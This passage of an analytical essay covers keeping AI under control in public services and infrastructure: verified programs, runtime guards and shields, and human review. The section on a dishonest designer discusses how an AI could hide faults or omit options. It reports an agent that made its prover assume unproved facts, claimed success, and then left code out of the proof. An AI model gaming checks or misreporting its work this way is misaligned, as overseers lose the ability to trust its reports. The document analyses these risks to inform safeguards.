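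The simulator would be harder to copy. Google DeepMind acknowledges that AlphaEvolve suits only problems in which a program can score the candidates. Computing jobs also don't react to the rule that places them, so old records are a fair test of a new rule. But companies bidding for public contracts would study a new procurement rule and change their bids, and a simulator that replayed last year's bids wouldn't account for those changes.

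Google has since used AlphaEvolve on other parts of its infrastructure. In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had improved the rules by which Spanner, Google's large distributed database, reorganises stored data. With the new rules, Spanner writes 20% less data for each unit a user asks it to save. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for choosing which data to keep in fast memory, in two days instead of months of human work. It also proposed a circuit so counterintuitive that an engineer could hardly have foreseen it, and Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. The unexpected design was welcome because chip designers can check a circuit before they manufacture it. These were all technical problems with measurable results, and none required anyone to decide what was fair.

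### What a proof adds

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Engineers write the specification in a formal language, somebody writes the proof, and a separate program called a proof checker checks each step. This suits mediated control well because the checker rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it, so an AI that often makes mistakes can write the proof without anyone having to trust the AI.

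Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, give an example from a program that keeps bank accounts. In plain English, the property to prove is:

```
For every account number and every ledger:
if no account in the ledger has that number,
then a newly created account with that number has a balance of 0.
```

Suppose the program creates an account by adding an entry with the new number and a balance of 0, and looks up a balance by finding the entry with the right number. No older entry has the new number, so the program finds the new entry, whose balance is 0. This reasoning doesn't depend on the particular number or ledger, so it holds for all of them, whereas testing a million ledgers would check only those million.

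#### What AI systems have proved so far

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) explains that verified software has been rare because people had to write the proofs by hand. It reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now do this work better than systems built for it.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected more than 10,000 specifications and asked language models for a program and a proof. The models usually had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages between attempts. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, whereas a Lean user must supply more of the steps. Most tasks needed only a single function. On a simpler task, proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best success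 rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

Whole programs are harder to verify, because a change in one part can break proofs in another. Ye and colleagues adapted 43 real software projects, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. The best agent met every specification in 27 projects, and no agent did so in ten of the others. On the hard projects, agents tried to prove each specification separately when they needed intermediate results that several proofs could share. The researchers gave no credit for partial success, because even one unproved specification could leave a fault undetected. A government would have to apply the same rule to a payment system.

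Some engineers have nevertheless used AI to produce verified software on a large scale. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes nearly 78,000 lines of security software, almost all of it written by AI agents. Philipp, who works for the German company secunet, directed the agents but wrote no code or proofs himself. A prover, which searches for proofs automatically, established 49,280 separate facts about the software. He spent about six hours supervising the agents' work on one encryption scheme, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program. From this he estimates that verification now needs 20 to 40 times less supervision, though he calls the single comparison illustrative.

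The achievement is smaller than the number of proofs suggests. For most modules, the prover showed only that the program would not fail in certain ways, such as by reading outside its memory. It proved that the results were correct for a few simpler modules.

#### What a proof leaves out

The bank's specification covers only the new account. A program that created the account and emptied all the others would meet it, and the checker would accept the proof. Someone would have to anticipate this and add a line requiring the other balances to stay the same.

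Philipp found the same kind of gap in working software. An agent wrote a program for setting up encrypted connections and swapped two inputs in the formula for the keys. The program passed every proof because the specification didn't state the order of the inputs. The two computers appeared to connect, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tried the program with OpenSSH, a widely used program for the same purpose. Another program encoded messages correctly only for the smallest version of an encryption scheme, and standard test values for the larger versions exposed the fault. He concludes that reliability came from proofs, tests and human review together.

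Specialists also write faulty specifications. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Ye and colleagues reviewed theirs by hand but missed several errors, which agents exposed by proving that a specification was impossible to meet or that the model answer violated it. Such proofs are a useful check for contradictions, but they would not catch a consistent specification that demands the wrong thing.

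A proof that the Robodebt program followed its averaging formula would have succeeded, even though the formula produced false debts. But if the specification had been that nobody who reported their earnings correctly owes money, the proof would have failed, and a good prover might have produced a counterexample like the woman who worked for half the year. Proofs can therefore help a ministry most when lawyers and claimants' advocates help write the specification.

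### Laws and regulations drafted by AI

AI-drafted law resembles mediated control, because a statute is also a design that people approve before it takes effect. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build a single map of federal and local laws, linked to court rulings, official procedures and public services. An AI system will use the map to track the effects of laws and suggest amendments. The government expects to make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

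People in the Emirates still enact the laws, but the approval step is weaker than the one Rivelli has in mind. The Federal National Council, the country's nearest equivalent to a parliament, is mainly advisory, and an electoral college chooses only half its members.

American agencies have applied AI mainly to regulations. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump had set up to cut spending, had built an AI tool to find rules that no statute required. The department aimed to remove about half of some 200,000 federal rules. The housing department had already used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft new regulations with Google's Gemini, and that the department's chief lawyer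 had told staff the rules only had to be good enough, not perfect or even very good.

Federal law subjects these drafts to a check that many computer programs lack. For most regulations, an agency must publish its proposal, take public comments and answer the important ones. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency's reasoning is inadequate. But in April 2025, Trump told agencies to skip the comments when repealing rules they considered unlawful, which removes the check from part of the work the tool was built to speed up.

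The volume of drafts is also a problem. Even at only two hours each, checking 100,000 proposed repeals would take 100 lawyers about a year. An agency that drafts much faster without hiring more reviewers will spend less time checking each draft.

Legal drafts also can't go through the tests that made AlphaEvolve's rule safe to adopt. Nobody can prove that a statute is fair, and officials and judges interpret its words after it passes, whereas a computer runs a program as written. Tax and benefit rules are a partial exception, because governments have programs, such as EUROMOD for the European Union, that calculate what a sample of households would pay and receive under a proposed rule. A ministry could have an AI draft 50 versions of a benefit formula and compare their effects on poor families before parliament saw any of them. If the drafts were for a law on police powers or free speech,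 the ministry could judge them only by argument.

### Objections to separating design from operation

#### Fixed programs can still surprise

A system run by fixed programs instead of an AI can still behave in surprising ways, because some fixed programs are as hard to predict as the cellular automaton. Rivelli answers that engineers can choose programs formally verified not to behave this way, and can monitor the others while they run. He does not explain how engineers would verify this.

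A better reply is that engineers can often prove that a program is safe without predicting what it will do. Suppose a program sets a generator's output using a calculation too complicated for anyone to predict, but its last line reduces any result above 100 megawatts to 100. That line is enough to prove that the output will never exceed 100 megawatts.

Proving a program correct handles surprises inside the program but not those that come from its surroundings. Engineers who tried to prove that the relay that started the 1965 blackout was correct would have found nothing wrong with it. They would have needed a proof about the whole grid, with an accurate model of how the lines affected one another. Monitoring would not have helped either, because the other lines tripped too quickly for anyone to step in.

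#### Reviewers may not understand what they approve

Rivelli claims that one advantage of mediated control is that AI could design programs far more complex than people can write. But he also wants people to understand those programs before approving them, and these aims conflict. He concedes that even modular, well-documented programs could become too intricate for people to understand, which would bring back the opacity he wants to avoid. Documentation is a doubtful remedy because the same AI writes both the program and the explanation, and a mistaken explanation can be as fluent as a correct one.

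Proofs can reduce the work of reviewing a program, because reviewers can concentrate on what it guarantees and leave the details to a proof checker. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how Claude Code agents worked in parallel to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. The project contains 1.6 million lines, mostly proofs, and nobody has to read most of them as long as the checker accepts the proofs and the main theorem is the one the engineers wanted. An automatic report lists the assumptions that theorem depends on.

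A reviewer of xv6 can therefore concentrate on the main theorem and its assumptions. Probably no one could write a similar theorem for a good benefits system. A ministry could specify that payments stay within the law and that equal cases get equal amounts, but a formula could meet both requirements and still leave many families in hardship. Someone would have to understand the formula itself to judge whatever the requirements don't cover.

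#### A dishonest designer could hide faults

An AI with its own aims might hide a fault in a program it designs. For example, a payment program could work correctly except when a payment's 64-bit reference number is one particular value out of 18 billion billion. Testers who tried a million numbers a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all.

Rivelli admits that no framework can guarantee safety against a sufficiently advanced and deceptive AI, but he argues that mediated control reduces the danger. The AI only designs programs. Its training covers mainly science and engineering and leaves out much of what people have written about manipulation and power. People guide its work, and the program that ends up in control cannot deceive anyone.

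The last of these points is weak, because a program that can't deceive anyone can still carry out its designer's deception. Technical training also protects less than it seems to, since hiding a fault from a test is a programming skill. Philipp gave one agent a purely technical job, and when it could not prove some facts, it inserted a command that made the prover assume them, then reported success. After he banned this, the agent left many parts of the code out of the proof. Human review caught the false assumptions. This doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive, but a dishonest designer could use the same methods more carefully.

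A complete proof is much better protection than testing because it has to cover every input. An attempt to prove that every payment equals the amount due would fail because of the one bad reference number, but a proof that the program never crashes would succeed despite the fault. The protection therefore depends on a specification that the designer can't weaken and a checker that it can't fool.

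*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) warns that agents can produce convincing evidence for incorrect software as easily as they can produce verified software. The project behind it treats every agent as untrusted by default, protects the specifications and documents every remaining assumption. It also treats solvers, the programs that many provers use to settle logical questions, as untrusted, because an agent could exploit a bug in one to pass a check. A solver must produce a certificate for each answer, which a small verified program then checks. The agents wrote these checking programs, and each one was proved correct.

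An AI could still influence the choice of design by leaving good options out. If it offers parliament five formulas that all suit its purpose, voting on them will not reveal a good one it omitted. Parliament could ask for rival proposals from other AI systems and from people, although models from different companies often favour the same answer.

#### Climate and economic policy may not fit fixed rules

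Rivelli acknowledges that fixed programs might not be able to handle a changing climate or a world economy. The right program might be too complex to write, too slow to run or impossible to understand, and officials might then turn to neural networks. He suggests reserving mediated control for systems where safety matters most. In other systems, a fixed program could still be the main controller, while a neural network interpreted the inputs or adjusted a few settings within limits.

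An economy is both critical and poorly understood, so sorting systems by how critical they are does not solve the problem. In the mixed arrangement, the neural network helps run the system, so safety depends on the limits placed on the network as well as on the fixed program.

Fixed rules can do more in these fields than the objection implies, since a rule can specify how to respond to events, as the inflation rule did for shocks. Switzerland introduced a levy on heating fuels in 2008 at 12 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide. Under the rules, the levy rose in steps whenever emissions missed their targets, so nobody had to forecast emissions correctly. By 2022 it had reached 120 francs.

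When something unforeseen happens, people have to change the rules, and AI makes this quick and easy. A parliament can debate a new version of the program every year, but if the AI writes one every night and an official approves it each morning, the AI is in effect operating the system, even though a fixed program makes every decision. Mediated control therefore needs a limit on how often the program may change, and Rivelli does not propose one. Frequent changes would also make it harder for people to plan.

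#### Government could become technocratic

Critics might also fear a society in which experts and their programs settle everything. Rivelli responds by separating "systems of necessity" from "domains of freedom". Programs designed by AI would run infrastructure and essential services, while art, personal life, culture and social life would stay largely free of them. He draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished finding efficient means to a given end from discussing with others which ends to pursue. Programs are good at finding means, but people need to keep the discussion of ends for themselves.

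Benefits offices are hard to place in either group because they provide an essential service but also have to decide how many honest claimants to refuse in order to stop one fraud. Suppose one formula wrongly refuses 100 people and pays 1,000 who are not entitled, while another wrongly refuses 1,000 and pays 100 who are not entitled. Nobody can prove which is better. If engineers give both mistakes the same weight in the evaluator, they have made a political decision, and the AI will search for formulas that follow from it. Parliament would then be voting on a formula whose aims the engineers had already chosen. It could keep more control by voting on the scoring before the search begins.

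English courts also require some public bodies to listen to new arguments, which officials who act as "human computers" could not do. Rivelli suggests that human operators could handle exceptional circumstances, but the procedure would have to let an ordinary clerk recognise an exceptional case and pass it on.

He accepts that somebody will control the prompts, and calls this an old problem of political power in a new form. He thinks that, at worst, it is unlikely to be more dangerous than the present control of nuclear weapons. That is a low standard for a benefits office, where voters can reasonably expect to know who wrote the AI's instructions and be able to replace them.

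## Limits enforced while the system is running

Mediated control keeps the AI away from live decisions. Control engineers have another arrangement, in which the AI operates the system but a simpler mechanism, here called a guard, checks each action first and can substitute a different one. The AI can then try anything within safe operating limits, and engineers need to prove only that the guard is correct, not the AI.

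### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), where one of his examples is sorting a list. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to prove correct, but a short program can check that the fast program's output is in order by comparing each item with the next. The system also has to make sure that the fast program has not lost or changed any items. If the output is out of order or arrives too late, the system sorts the original list by a slow method that engineers have proved correct. The user therefore always gets a correct list, even if the fast program has many mistakes.

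Sha's Simplex design for machines has three parts. A complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better. A simple controller, which engineers understand thoroughly, stands by. A guard monitors the state of the machine and hands control to the simple controller before the complex one can do damage. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which had a new flight controller and a second one based on the proven control laws of the older 747.

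A program can check a sorted list before anyone uses it. In physical systems, the guard has to predict where an action could lead before allowing it, because some actions, such as releasing water from a dam, can't be undone.

### A reservoir with a slow gate

Suppose an AI controls the gate of a reservoir whose level must never exceed 50 metres. The reservoir covers 3.6 square kilometres, so every 100 cubic metres per second of inflow above the outflow raises the level by 10 centimetres an hour. Engineers expect an inflow of at most 400 cubic metres per second. The gate takes an hour to open, and during that hour the outflow grows steadily from zero to 500 cubic metres per second.

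If the guard orders the gate open during the worst flood, the water keeps rising for 48 minutes, until the outflow has caught up with the inflow. It rises 16 centimetres in that time. The AI makes a new proposal every 15 minutes, and with the gate shut the water can rise 10 centimetres before the guard gets another chance to act. The guard can therefore let the gate stay shut only if the level is at most 49.74 metres. In general, it needs

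$$h+\frac{1}{A}\left(q\,\Delta+\frac{q^2}{2r}\right)\le H$$

where *h* is the present level, *H* the limit, *A* the surface area, *q* the largest inflow, Δ the time between decisions and *r* the rate at which the outflow grows as the gate opens. The formula also assumes that the open gate can release at least *q*.

One afternoon, the AI tries to hold water back until evening, when electricity sells for more:

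1. The guard reads a level of 49.70 metres and finds the gate shut.
2. The AI proposes keeping it shut for another 15 minutes.
3. The guard adds 10 centimetres for those 15 minutes and 16 for the time the water would keep rising afterwards. The highest possible level is 49.96 metres.
4. This is below the limit, so the guard allows the proposal.

The inflow turns out to be 300 cubic metres per second, and 15 minutes later the level is 49.775 metres. The AI makes the same proposal. This time the water could reach 50.035 metres, so the guard rejects the proposal and opens the gate. If the inflow does not change, the level peaks at 49.865 metres.

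A guard that acted only when the water reached the 50-metre limit would be too late. In the worst flood, the level would climb to 50.16 metres and stay above the limit for two and a half hours. Even 49.90 metres is too high with the gate shut, because if the worst flood arrived then, the gate could not open fast enough to keep the water within the limit.

### Shields for controllers that learn

Working out the safe levels by hand is practical for one gate but not for a machine with thousands of possible states. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, found a way to build a guard automatically. They call it a shield and designed it for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the level never exceeds 50 metres", and supply a simplified model of the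 surroundings. A program then does the rest:

1. It lists every state that breaks no rule.
2. It removes each state from which every available action could, with bad luck, lead outside the list.
3. It repeats this until no more states drop out.
4. While the system runs, the shield allows an action only if all its possible results are on the remaining list. Otherwise it substitutes an action that qualifies.

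For the reservoir, the first round removes levels from which the water could pass the limit within 15 minutes no matter what anyone did. The second extends this to 30 minutes, and so on. The shield doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it could override a language model as easily as a neural network trained on one task. Alshiekh and colleagues wanted it to intervene only when necessary, since a shield that kept the gate open all day would be safe but useless. In their simulations, shielded controllers performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better.

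Similar guards already override people. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried a program that predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a terrain map and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. The program waits as long as it safely can, because pilots often fly low on purpose. Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, credits the program with saving at least ten pilots.

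A strict shield blocks every action that could possibly end badly, and in some systems this leaves nothing to do. Engineers can instead accept a small risk, but small risks accumulate. If a shield allows any action with a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 and the controller takes such an action every hour, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 58%. Researchers are still working on limits for the total risk, the subject of *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026). (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which chance partly determines the result of each action.)

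### Cooling Google's data centres

Google has used a learned controller with a guard since 2018. Two years earlier, DeepMind had built an AI that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. Google then let a newer version apply its own settings:

1. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
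2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use.
3. The AI discards options about which its predictions are too uncertain and chooses the one that should use the least energy within the safety constraints.
4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen settings against its limits before applying them.
5. Operators can switch the AI off at any time, and the ordinary rules take over again.

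Google reported that the energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over the first nine months. One operator was surprised that the AI had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. DeepMind had kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes later trials with Trane, a maker of building controls, which saved about 9% and 13% of energy at two sites. The sites differ too much from a data centre for a comparison to show why the savings were smaller, but the team reports that keeping the controller within its constraints was one of the difficulties.

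Cooling suits this arrangement well because temperatures usually change slowly, sensors measure them easily, and the old controller can take over. None of these systems used a language model, so their record is evidence that the guard works, but not that language models make good controllers.

Controllers of this type could also help a power grid by reducing demand. RAND modelled automatic control of heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings during one very cold week in Europe. In the model, this control more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%, but automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

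### Power grids and city services

Learned controllers that switch power lines have mostly run in simulators. RTE, the French transmission grid operator, has organised competitions in which AI controllers try to keep a simulated grid running through faults and changes in demand. *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management*, by Zhou, Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu (2021), describes the program that won both parts of the 2020 contest. A neural network proposed a small set of switching actions, a simulator tested each one, and the program applied the best action that broke no constraint.

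This gives less protection than the reservoir's guard because the contest's simulator looked only one step ahead. An action could pass the test and still leave the grid in a state from which no later action could save it. A full shield would have to rule out such states in advance, which is hard for a large grid because its lines can be open or closed in an enormous number of combinations.

Language-model agents can also have a guard. *SORA-ATMAS* (Antuley, Siddiqui and colleagues) puts a layer of rules above agents that handle weather, traffic and safety in a simulated smart city. One rule lets the traffic agent reroute vehicles only under validated weather conditions. That could keep cars off a flooded road, but the rule doesn't check whether the new route sends heavy traffic past a school.

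### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, tried to extend guards to much more capable AI through its £59 million programme, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme set out to provide "quantitative safety guarantees". One such guarantee might be that a reservoir has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of overflowing in a year, provided that the model of the river is right.

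David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, and colleagues describe the general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification within the model. ARIA planned an AI "gatekeeper" that would use such models and proofs to control the risks of other AI systems.

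In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped choosing a team to develop the programme's machine-learning part. Commercial models had improved so fast that Dalrymple expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's money, and he thought the selection would more likely than not end without a winner. ARIA moved its effort to tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.

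Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original thesis aimed to demonstrate economic benefits in safety-critical domains. ARIA has said that its first practical efforts will probably concern cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are correct. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. This work could make guards more trustworthy, since a guard is software. But it leaves open how to write an adequate model of a power grid or an economy, which is the harder part of the original plan.

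### Advice to operators of industrial equipment

The joint guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 recommends most of Sha's design without using his term for it. It says operators should set safe operating bounds, decide in advance when equipment will go back to a system without AI, and keep ordinary automation or manual control as a fallback. Where an AI changes the control logic, it recommends adding safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or other points at which a person can intervene.

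The agencies go further than Sha by advising operators to limit how far AI can actively control a plant without a person involved. They also warn that adding AI inevitably creates new ways for a plant to fail, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. Staff therefore need to keep practising manual operation for it to remain a useful fallback.

The agencies' voluntary guidance advises against using language models for safety decisions, but this may not rule out a language model with a guard. The guidance uses "safety" only for physical safety. If a proven guard limited the water level, a language model could still propose how much water to release for electricity. However, the agencies see little role for language models this close to the equipment. They place them mainly in business networks, perhaps working on data exported from the plant, and expect simpler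 predictive models in the control layers.

In May 2026, CISA and other agencies, from five countries in all, followed it with separate guidance on AI agents. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), the guidance covers cybersecurity risks, particularly in critical infrastructure and defence. Guards need cybersecurity because an attacker, or an agent with too many permissions, could change the limits they enforce.

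Energy specialists also want to understand the AI itself. *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), guidance from the British energy regulator Ofgem, adds detail on transparency and explainability because companies are using more advanced AI and more agents. T&D World's *Securing the Grid While Adopting AI* advises against letting a model even make recommendations that affect the grid's reliability if nobody can explain its logic to an auditor. Sha's design requires engineers to understand only the guard, not the complex controller. That is enough to keep the water below the limit, but an auditor may also need to know why one town got less electricity than another.

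*AI governance and OT security for critical infrastructure*, a preprint Rana released in April 2026, covers the management of grid AI more broadly. It proposes a framework called AAIGF-E, with 111 controls in 11 areas of risk. In auditing, a "control" is any measure that reduces a risk, including a policy or a record. The framework supplements the mandatory security rules for the North American grid, which Rana says don't cover the integrity of AI models, gradual changes in their accuracy or their influence on operators. It is one researcher's proposal, and no regulator requires it. A utility could also keep excellent records of its AI and still have nothing that stops a bad switching action in time.

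### Where guards fail

#### The model or the sensors are wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of shielding is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe. The reservoir's guard, for example, assumes an inflow of at most 400 cubic metres per second. If a flood brings 480 just after the guard has let the gate stay shut at 49.74 metres, the water will reach 50.09 metres, even though the guard has followed its formula correctly.

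The guard also works only if opening the gate is safe. If the river below could carry only 350 cubic metres per second without flooding a village, the worst flood would still raise the reservoir by 5 centimetres an hour with the guard releasing that much. To keep the reservoir within its limit during a 24-hour flood, the guard would have to start with the water about 1.3 metres below that limit. Its design would therefore have to account for how long floods last as well as how large they are.

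A reservoir at Taum Sauk in Missouri failed in December 2005 because its gauges had come loose and gave readings that were too low, so the pumps kept filling it. Backup probes should have stopped the pumps, but they sat higher than the lowest part of the wall, and the water ran over the wall without reaching them. The wall collapsed and released more than a billion gallons. The flood destroyed the home of a park superintendent, whose family survived. No AI was involved, but an AI relying on the same gauges would have done no better. A guard should therefore have its own sensors, and engineers should test the whole system on the real structure.

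#### Frequent interventions wear out the protection

Suppose a guard fails once in every 10,000 times it should act. If the AI needs correcting once a month, a dangerous action will get through about once every 830 years. If it needs correcting ten times a day, one will get through about once every 2.7 years.

An AI trained with a guard may come to depend on it. If the AI still receives the full reward when the guard corrects it, training gives it no incentive to stay within the limit on its own, and it may become dangerous when engineers switch the guard off for maintenance. Engineers can reduce this problem by penalising the AI for each correction during training and by treating a rise in corrections as a fault.

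#### Harm within the limits

The reservoir's guard would let the AI shut the gate for weeks in a dry summer because the level would stay below 50 metres, even as the river dried up and farmers downstream lost their crops. Engineers could add a minimum outflow, but only if they had thought of it. RAND gives an example from the grid, where an AI might improve overall performance by diverting energy away from older, less efficient homes. This could leave some of the poorest households cold even though every voltage was normal.

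Separate guards can also miss harm that controllers cause together. Each of the two regional schedules that overloaded a shared power line would have passed its own guard's checks. Somebody would have to divide the line's capacity between the regions or build one guard that monitors both.

#### Tight limits leave little room for invention

The guard keeps 26 centimetres free, which prevents the AI from storing 936,000 cubic metres of water. A wider margin would protect against larger floods but give the AI fewer chances to use the water well. Similarly, restricting AI operators to small changes in RAND's simulation lost most of the gain.

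Better information can reduce the margin the guard needs. If a dry-season forecast could guarantee an inflow of at most 100 cubic metres per second, only 3.5 centimetres would be enough. A faster gate would also reduce the margin. The AI's room to invent therefore depends partly on ordinary engineering, and an operator who can't afford better forecasts or a faster gate may gain little from a cleverer AI.

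#### Welfare and justice have no agreed safe states

A guard for a benefits office would lack most of what the reservoir's guard relies on. No gauge measures whether a family can pay its rent, and the office may hear of an eviction only weeks after the decision that caused it. People also disagree about how many wrongful refusals are acceptable.

The office has no harmless fallback either. Withholding a payment can leave someone hungry, while paying every doubtful claim could break the law and encourage fraud. A judge deciding on bail has the same problem, because jail harms a defendant who would have caused no trouble, and release may endanger someone else. ARIA has funded six teams, with backgrounds including economics, law and practical philosophy, to explore how specifications could reflect social values. People would still have to decide what to do in these cases, though the teams' work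 may clarify the options.

An office can enforce narrower limits. A guard could stop an AI from cutting any payment by more than a tenth unless a clerk agreed, or halt all decisions if weekly refusals reached twice their usual number. Before the Robodebt scheme, Australian officials checked about 20,000 cases a year by hand. The scheme later sent out that many notices in a week. A limit on the pace of notices would have stopped it almost immediately, but ministers wanted the increase and could have raised the limit.

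## Human approval, appeal and responsibility

Institutions usually ask a person to check decisions whose quality can't be measured. Ministers and companies often promise to keep "a human in the loop", which can mean any of four jobs. An approver accepts or rejects each decision before it takes effect. A monitor watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. An appeal body reopens a decision after someone complains. An accountable person explains the outcome to a parliament, a court or the public and bears the consequences.

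| Role | What it can catch | How fast | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | Mistakes that show in the file | Before any harm, if there is time to read | Plausible mistakes, and facts missing from the file |
| Watching and stepping in | Unusual patterns, such as a jump in refusals | Seconds to days | Single wrong decisions, and anything faster than a person can react |
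| Hearing appeals | Decisions that hurt someone who can complain | Weeks to years | Mistakes in a person's favour, and victims who stay silent |
| Answering for the outcome | Bad goals and careless deployment | Months to years | Individual cases |

All four can work on a benefits claim. On a power grid, an approver can read tomorrow's schedule, but in 1965 the lines tripped within three seconds, too fast for anyone to step in.

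Even a few more seconds may not be enough for a person to step in. In March 2018, a test car that Uber's software was driving killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never identified her correctly. Uber relied on a person in the driver's seat to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. The board blamed her inattention, but it also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works well.

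People can appeal only if they know that something has gone wrong and have the energy to fight it. The health-policy organisation KFF (2025) found that private insurers in the American Medicare programme refused 3.2 million requests for treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed against about 12% of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 82% of those. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest, so the other refusals may have been wrong less often. But a low appeal rate is poor evidence that a system decides well.

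Public procurement is better suited to appeals, because losing bidders have money at stake and lawyers to advise them. European Union law also makes public bodies wait at least ten days between announcing the winner of a large contract and signing it, so losing bidders can complain while the decision is still easy to undo.

### Reviewing 20,000 decisions a day

Suppose an AI decides 20,000 claims a day and a person must approve each one. If each approval takes two minutes, the office needs about 83 approvers working eight-hour days. If a proper reading takes ten minutes, the office needs about 417. Approving one AI-designed program before it goes into service takes far less attention than approving every decision an AI makes.

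The office could read only a sample. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, there are 200 mistakes a day, and the choices look like this:

| What reviewers read | Decisions a day | Reviewers needed | Mistakes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20,000 | 83 | 200 |
| A random 1% | 200 | 1 | About 2 |
| The 5% the AI is least sure of | 1,000 | 4 | 100, if half the mistakes are there |

The single reviewer lets about 198 wrong decisions through each day, so a random sample is a poor substitute for approval. It works much better for monitoring. A new fault that affects 5% of claims would produce about ten wrong decisions in the first day's sample. A fault that affects one claim in 10,000 would take an average of about 50 working days to appear in the sample, and by then it would have harmed about 100 people.

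Reviewing only the doubtful cases saves work, but it is effective only if the AI reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. On one of two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were not noticeably better than older ones at identifying their own wrong answers. An office that reviews the doubtful cases therefore also needs to check a random sample of the confident ones.

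Approvers may also read a wrong decision without noticing that it is wrong. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30%. If approvers missed mistakes in claims at that higher rate, 60 of the 200 would get past all 83 of them. This figure is only a rough guide, because checking a claim is different from searching a picture. But it suggests that as the AI improves and its mistakes become rarer, each one may be harder for a person to spot.

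### Whether people notice a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept wrong advice from a machine, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not report it. Most older experiments on it used cockpit instruments and simple alarms. Language models may make this bias worse because they usually give fluent reasons for their wrong answers.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. Everyone got six written cases, with advice from GPT-4o that they were free to ignore. One group got sound advice. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%. Since the second group got sound advice on the other three cases, the drop on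 the cases with faulty advice was probably about twice the 12-point average difference. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output critically. The experiment was small, and it had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, 2026) compared people who had a chatbot with people working alone. Participants solved puzzles that tempt people into a wrong first answer, while the researchers secretly controlled whether the chatbot's answers were right. In the first of three experiments, having the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered it by 15 when they were wrong. The effect remained in a later experiment, in which participants were paid for each correct answer and told immediately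 how they had done. Paying approvers for accuracy is therefore unlikely to eliminate the problem.

The design of the approver's screen can also affect how many errors get through. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions. Some had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and they let more wrong suggestions through. Many offices would set up the same arrangement without thinking about it, by letting staff approve a decision with one click but making them write a new one if they reject it. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors, which is a reason not to staff a review team only with enthusiasts.

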